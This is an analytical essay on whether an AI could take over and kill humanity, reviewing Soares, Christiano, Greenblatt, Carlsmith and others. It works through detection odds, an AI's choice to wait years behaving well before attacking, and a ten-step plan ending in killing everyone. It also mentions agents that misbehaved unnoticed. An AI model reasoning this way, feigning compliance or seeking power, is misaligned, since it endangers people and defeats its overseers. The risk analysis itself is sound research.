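In the disagreement over salvage and solar panels, the proponent also asked why an AI couldn't take power as Joseph Stalin did. Stalin became dictator of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence, even though people could have stopped him. The critic answered that Stalin's rise took years. He already held a powerful post in the party, formed alliances and broke them when it suited him, and used violence mainly once he was ahead. He also took over a working state, so he didn't have to build an economy from nothing. Both agreed that an AI might win in roughly this way. But Stalin's power consisted of people who obeyed him, so he could never have done without them. An AI that rose in the same way would control a human society, but it would still need robots before it could safely end that society.

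A proponent who relies on AI taking control first therefore has to explain which institutions it captures, in what order, and why people couldn't take them back. That explanation requires less than a complete plan for extinction, and it is safer to publish because it is mostly about economics and politics. Kulveit and colleagues' version provides more of it than the other two do. It explains why people would hand over control but is weaker on why they could never recover it, since governments have sometimes reversed harmful trends that were profitable at first.

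### Does delay favour people?

The need for robots supports mukashi's view that a slow takeover would give people time to work on safety. If a rogue AI outside the company that made it can't keep itself running, the main danger for some years comes from AIs inside the companies, where staff can monitor them. Time to think helps the weaker side, just as a weaker chess player does better with an hour than with three minutes.

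But people would have to use the time. One sceptic about human resistance asked why voters who won't support a halt to AI today would support one when their jobs and pensions depend on AI. A large country that refused to use AI would fall behind those that used it, both economically and militarily. Anyone who warned about the takeover might look like a conspiracy theorist.

The reply was that research into AI is different from an open takeover, and that nuclear powers would probably use force if they saw an AI seize another country. That is plausible, and it gives the AI a reason to avoid anything that looks like a seizure. In the gradual version, there is no moment of seizure. Machines do slightly more each year, and it becomes clear only afterwards when people lost the ability to reverse the change.

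Delay therefore helps most against a plan with visible stages, such as suddenly filling a country with robot factories, and least when people welcome every stage. People could improve their chances by deciding beforehand which changes should make them stop. They might require that human crews remain able to run the power grid without AI, and test this every year. That would cost money and wouldn't protect against everything, but it would keep an AI partly dependent on people, which gives it a reason to cooperate.

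### What an AI in control would do with people

A takeover doesn't have to end in extinction, but it would remove some of the practical obstacles. An AI already in control wouldn't have to hide the enormous industry needed to make the whole planet uninhabitable, including the remote islands and valleys where people might otherwise survive.

One suggestion is that AIs might cause extinction without violence by keeping people so contented that they have too few children, and then waiting. If every generation were half the size of the one before, it would take twenty generations, or more than five hundred years, for 8 billion people to become fewer than 8,000. Some groups would probably go on having large families, so the AIs would eventually have to interfere with them.

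Whether an AI would bother to kill us depends on its motives. Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the standard answer in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to us but could use the energy in living things and the far greater energy in the sun. If it surrounded the sun with machines to collect that energy, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to get rid of them than to watch them forever.

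Soares expects readers to object that we don't kill all the cows. He answers that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful, and that the number of horses fell sharply once people had cars. Most of the remaining horses are there because somebody likes them. An AI that liked having people around would spare us too, but Soares doesn't think anyone knows how to build one.

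Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a takeover was about 50% likely to involve billions of deaths, not 99%, and that the post hadn't explained why the figure was even that high. He asked how much an AI would gain by killing us. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month, which he guessed would lose it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually reach. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting animals they will never see. If the AI has so little at stake, even a very slight preference for or against our survival could decide whether it kills us.

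Another participant made a similar calculation about Soares's worry that people would build a rival. An advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and the guards would use little energy compared with what a human body needs to stay alive.

Christiano thought that other causes of death were more likely than indifference. If AIs fought one another, one that stopped to protect people might lose, even though protecting them would take very few resources in peacetime. A weak AI might kill large numbers of people because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning. An AI might also have a goal incompatible with our survival, such as turning the whole Earth into a data centre.

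Soares answered that the post was only about an AI that doesn't care about us at all, and that whether AIs would care slightly was a separate question. He also doubted there would be long fights over resources. This is a fair defence of the post, but a conclusion about all superintelligences also needs an answer to whether they would care slightly, and Soares mostly pointed readers elsewhere for that.

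Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote up the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, tried to put numbers on the outcome. He guesses, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He gives three routes:

| Why people die | Chance of extinction after a takeover |
|---|---|
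| The AI's industry expands until people can't live on Earth | 15% |
| Killing people helps the AI to win or to keep power | 5%, if its industry doesn't cause extinction |
| The AI has a motive to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 4% |

Most of the uncertainty is in the 15%. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that AIs would have at least a small reason to keep people alive. They might care slightly about people, or expect a reward from someone else who does, possibly aliens they meet later. He gives a 20% chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or racing one another. That leaves about a 70% chance that a small reason alone gets people through the industrial expansion, which he raises somewhat because some AIs might care a great deal.

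His definitions affect the total. He counts extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover. He also doesn't count people as dead if the AI has copied their minds into a computer with their consent, so some futures he counts as survival might have no human bodies left.

Greenblatt calls his essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and his guesses have changed. In a comment under Soares's post, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then reduced it to about 20%. Other people's guesses vary widely. One writer's estimates imply that about 89% of people would die on average, compared with Greenblatt's half. A reader of his essay gave at most a 15% chance that an AI would care about us even slightly. The reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in a way that kept them alive and well, the AI probably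 wouldn't have taken over.

Another commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about people would save anyone. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy, and the AI could easily care more about a galaxy than about people.

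Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would give up a billionth of what it has, and that such an attitude is quite natural. Even people who try to maximise the total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader thought this was natural for humans but not for an AI that developers had trained to pursue rewards. Today's language models learn from human writing and then from rewards, so both have some reason for their expectations. Developers could test whether current models accept a small loss to spare someone who can't return the favour, and whether they still do so as the loss grows. A model that had learned to look kind would also pass, so the result would be better evidence about today's systems than about one that no longer needed anyone's approval.

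## Combining the steps into a probability

Greenblatt's estimates assume a successful takeover. To take over and then kill everyone, an AI would have to complete several difficult steps. Two people who agree on how hard each step is can still disagree greatly about the AI's chance of completing them all, because they combine the steps differently.

If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 35% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the plan has a 0.1% chance. These numbers are illustrations, as are any later ones that don't come from a named person or a survey.

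### Trying again

An AI that fails at a step may be able to try again, but simple multiplication counts only one try per step. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, leads people to catch and stop the AI with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing. The AI then gets a second try with probability 1 − *p* − *d*, a third with the square of that, and so on. Adding up its chances of succeeding on each try, the AI completes the step with probability *p* / (*p* + *d*).

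With *p* at 50%, the results for a ten-step plan look like this:

| Chance per try that people catch and stop the AI | Chance of completing a step | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 83% | 16% |
| 1% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% |

In the top row, the first failure ends the plan. The AI is equally skilled in all four rows, so the change from almost certain failure to almost certain success is due only to how well people can catch it.

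A clumsy AI can be as likely to succeed as a skilled one if people rarely notice its failures. With a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of capture per try, it again completes ten steps 16% of the time. But it needs about 17 tries per step, while the AI in the second row needs fewer than two. If each try takes a month, the clumsy AI needs about fourteen years to finish, and the skilled one needs less than a year and a half.

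Some of the agents that misbehaved in 2026 went unnoticed for weeks, which suggests that *d* can be low for activity on computers, though not necessarily for activity in a laboratory or factory. The formula assumes that *p* and *d* stay the same, but the AI could learn from a failure, or people could become more alert after one.

An AI may get only one try at an open attack. If it must complete nine hidden steps with *d* at 1%, and then an open attack with a 50% chance of working, its overall chance of success is about 42%. In this example, the attack is a bigger obstacle than the nine hidden steps combined.

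### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks nobody should estimate probabilities by multiplying stages. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains why, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each one, and multiplied these to get about 2% overall.

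By late March Trump had passed four stages. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75%. Arbital accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance. Silver's likely mistake was to treat the last two stages as coin tosses even if Trump passed the first four. A candidate who got that far was evidently stronger than Silver had assumed.

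The same thing can happen with an AI whose ability nobody knows. Suppose it is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at each of ten steps, or weak, with a 50% chance at each. Its chance of completing the plan is about 17%, because a strong AI would complete it 35% of the time and a weak one almost never. Its average chance at the first step is 70%, and using 70% for all ten steps would give less than 3%. That is too low because anyone who saw the AI complete nine steps should conclude that it was almost certainly strong and give it about a 90% chance at the tenth.

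People also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so a longer list of steps produces a lower combined probability. Someone who gives each of five steps 80% gets 33% overall. If a sceptic splits every step in two and the same person answers 80% again, the result drops to 11%, although the plan hasn't changed. To stay consistent, the person would have to give each half-step about 89%, which can feel overconfident.

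A list can also include stages that turn out to be unnecessary. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand. An AI might also skip a step that critics consider essential.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and if the plan needs every step. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far in calling the whole approach "a doomed methodology". Some plans do need many things to go right, and not listing them doesn't make them easier.

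### Counting routes

Having several routes to the same end raises the AI's chances. Five independent routes with a 10% chance each give it a 41% chance that at least one works. If all five succeed or fail together, it still has only 10%. Many cases fall in between, because the routes share one requirement, such as robots that can replace human workers, and differ in everything else. In each row of this table, any single route has a 10% chance:

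| Chance that the AI meets the shared requirement | Chance of each route if it does | Chance that at least one of five routes works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

A proponent who says there are many routes therefore also needs to say what they have in common. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes two ways AI could win, only one of which has to work. It could destroy humanity quickly, through powerful new technology or clever schemes, or it could gradually gain more power and resources than people have. One of Grace's own objections applies to both routes. She argues that people owe their power mostly to knowledge and cooperation built up over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across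 the ocean. If individual intelligence adds only a little to what a society can do, a single very clever AI would find both routes harder. But Grace guesses that AI systems would be good at learning from our accumulated knowledge and at cooperating, so this obstacle may not protect us for long.

People can also exaggerate the chance of each route. TFD, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance, the total is 18%. If someone puts each at 5%, which still seems modest, the total is 40%. TFD says that people rarely show this calculation. They just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave readers to imagine a large total.

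A commenter on *Why I don’t believe in doom* thought an AGI could try all its plans at once and wouldn't care if people noticed, because nobody could shut it down. But if people can stop the AI, a failed attempt may prevent it from trying its other plans. Suppose it tries five plans one after another, and each has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of getting the AI stopped. Its total chance of success is 23%, compared with 41% if failed attempts never get it stopped.

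### Whether the AI would try

A hostile AI with a poor chance of winning might decide not to try. Let *W* be the value to the AI of winning, *L* the value of losing, and *S* the value of waiting. If its chance of success is *q*, trying is worth *qW* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average. An AI that wants the highest average value tries only if this is more than *S*, which means that

*q* > (*S* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*).

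If winning is worth 100 to the AI, losing 0 and waiting 60, acting is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 60%. If it expects its developers to delete it soon, waiting might be worth only 5, and a 6% chance would be enough.

mukashi uses this kind of reasoning to argue against sudden doom. An AGI that wants to survive would see how many parts of a plan could go wrong, and might give up the plan or wait for years. But the value of waiting includes the chance to attack later. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of winning now and would have an 80% chance in five years, with a 25% risk that developers replace it in the meantime. If replacement is as bad for the AI as losing, waiting gives it a 60% chance of winning, so it waits. People would see five years of good behaviour and face twice the risk they would have faced from an immediate attack.

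The chances of an AI that was waiting might also improve suddenly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the example of other AIs having already thrown society into chaos.

Replacing models more often doesn't necessarily prevent an attack. If the risk of replacement in the example rose to 70%, the AI would have only a 24% chance of success if it waited, so it would do better to attack at once with a 30% chance. People would be safer if they kept the AI's later chances low and also made good behaviour worthwhile. An AI that could get 40 by working honestly, and never had more than a 30% chance of winning 100 by attacking, would have no reason to attack.

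The AI's choice of when to attack also affects the feasibility premise, which is about what would happen if it tried. An AI that judges its chances accurately and attacks only when they are above 60% would win most of its attacks, even if it rarely attacked. Showing that an attack would usually be hopeless is therefore a good reason to expect few attacks from such an AI, but not to expect those attacks to fail. An AI that misjudged its chances could attack too early and give people a warning.

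### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's report is one of the most careful attempts to put numbers on the whole argument. He divided the question of how likely an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI was by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true. Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked outside reviewers for their own numbers, and in 2023, 21 superforecasters answered the same questions. The table includes estimates from two of the reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Wallace, and the superforecasters' medians.

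| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 77% | 10% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that people still want to use | 40% | 75% | 30% | 58% |
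| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 95% | 25% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% | 75% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | No answer | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | 5% | 65% | 2% | 1% |

The fifth premise is the closest to the feasibility premise, and the estimates in the table differ most on it. Carlsmith gave it 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the loss of everything. He thought the world might still organize an effective response after damage on that scale.

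Wallace gave disempowerment 75%, but his overall estimate is low because he doubted that such AI would exist by 2070. So a low overall figure doesn't show that someone thinks people would win. The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

Some of the overall estimates are also higher than the premises imply. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. The product of a group's medians doesn't have to match its median overall estimate. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his estimate for that reason.

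He warns readers not to rely on the 5%. The result ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. A shorter version with three premises also gave about 5%, but he had tried to keep his answers consistent, so it isn't an independent check. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He still prefers numbers to phrases such as "significant risk" because numbers let people see where they disagree.

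None of these figures is a probability of human extinction. Carlsmith's first five premises give a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by 2070. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's guess of 25% for extinction after a takeover gives a slightly more than 1% chance of extinction. The result is rough because they defined their outcomes differently and Greenblatt allowed 300 years for the deaths.

Soares, who gave the highest of the reviewers' estimates, called Carlsmith's 5% "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He also thought Carlsmith had the structure backwards, because survival is what needs many things to go right. If people need ten things to go right and each has a 90% chance, they have about a 35% chance of surviving and a 65% chance of failing to.

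In a single attempt to kill everyone, the AI has to complete every necessary step, while people need to block only one. But over many years, people have to stop every attempt. If one AI a year made an attempt with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded within fifty years would be about 64%. That assumes people learned nothing from the failures, which seems unlikely if the failures were visible.

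### A ten-step plan on Twitter

Another proponent turned the feasibility premise into a series of Twitter polls. The AI in the polls is smarter and much faster than people, can copy itself, is loose on the internet and wants everyone dead. To make the test harder, it can't improve itself or invent anything fundamentally new. It follows a deliberately basic plan:

1. Get money and other resources.
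2. Get people to do what it wants, for money or for other reasons.
3. Accomplish things in the world.
4. Stop other superintelligences from existing.
5. Accumulate more power.
6. Repeat these steps as needed.
7. Carry on after people notice, because they don't shut down the internet and ban computers.
8. Put its own people in control.
9. Automate the infrastructure.
10. Kill everyone.

Respondents had to judge each step assuming that the earlier ones had worked. At the end, 34.1% thought the plan as a whole would probably work and 49.1% thought it wouldn't. They doubted the fourth step most, with 48.6% expecting it to fail and 43.7% expecting it to work. The proponent agreed that this step was the hard part, since rival superintelligences could fight back.

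About a third also thought the AI would probably fail at the last step, after it had taken control and automated everything it needed, which baffled the proponent. Some respondents may have expected a few people to hide successfully, but the proponent noticed that mostly the same 30% or so had rejected each of the last five steps. They were apparently answering from a general belief that AI couldn't do such things, rather than from the situation the poll described. Silver's forecast shows the same difficulty people have in imagining that the earlier steps succeeded and changing their minds accordingly.

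The polls reached an unusual group of people, and the share who expect the AI to win isn't the probability that it would. Counting the steps in the list is also a poor way to measure the work involved. The first two steps might take an afternoon, while "Accomplish things in the world" could cover years of experiments and construction.

One reader raised a better objection than most of the voters did. If the world is as vulnerable as the plan suggests, ambitious people ought to be exploiting its weaknesses far more often than they do. The reader saw the same "giant gaping hole" in their own picture of the world and thought that anyone with such a hole should be cautious about their conclusions. Another reader suggested that limited time, competing desires and unreliable partners hold people back. An AI with many cooperative copies might have less trouble with all of these, but researchers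 would have to test that.

### Arguments at each step, and chances to intervene

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability of extinction. Their October 2026 preprint asks for a separate argument for each transition on the way to extinction, because evidence for one doesn't automatically support the next. Blocking a transition can make a particular route less likely, but they say any conclusion about the total probability should also account for other routes and for weaknesses that the defences share.

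This avoids the false precision of multiplying guesses. But governments and companies have to decide how much to spend on prevention before all the arguments are complete, so they need at least a rough idea of the odds.

Critics often see the transitions as opportunities for people to stop the AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs this argument with five checkpoints. At four of them, people decide whether to build a superintelligence, give it control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, and let it near dangerous weapons. At the fifth, they might still be able to switch it off.

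Swoboda and his co-authors think the four checkpoints after the AI exists are weak. In their view, a superintelligence could get resources without people's permission, break into systems it hadn't been given access to, and make backups before anyone tried to switch it off. They may be right, but they mostly infer these abilities from the definition of superintelligence, and people who raise the feasibility objection dispute that inference.

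They are more hopeful that people will decide not to build a superintelligence, although people would have to recognise a dangerous system beforehand and agree to stop. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, and no leading company joined it. That is discouraging, but it is weaker evidence of what companies would do after a disaster that everyone could see.

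Critics who count checkpoints can wrongly treat them as independent, just as proponents can with routes. If people have five independent chances to stop an AI and each works half the time, the AI gets past all of them about 3% of the time. But if every checkpoint depends on people recognising that the AI is dangerous, and there is a 50% chance that they never do, the AI has at least a 50% chance of passing all five. A sixth checkpoint that relied on the same recognition wouldn't lower that minimum. A limit that applied to every AI, including those that seemed trustworthy, could still work if people failed to notice the danger.
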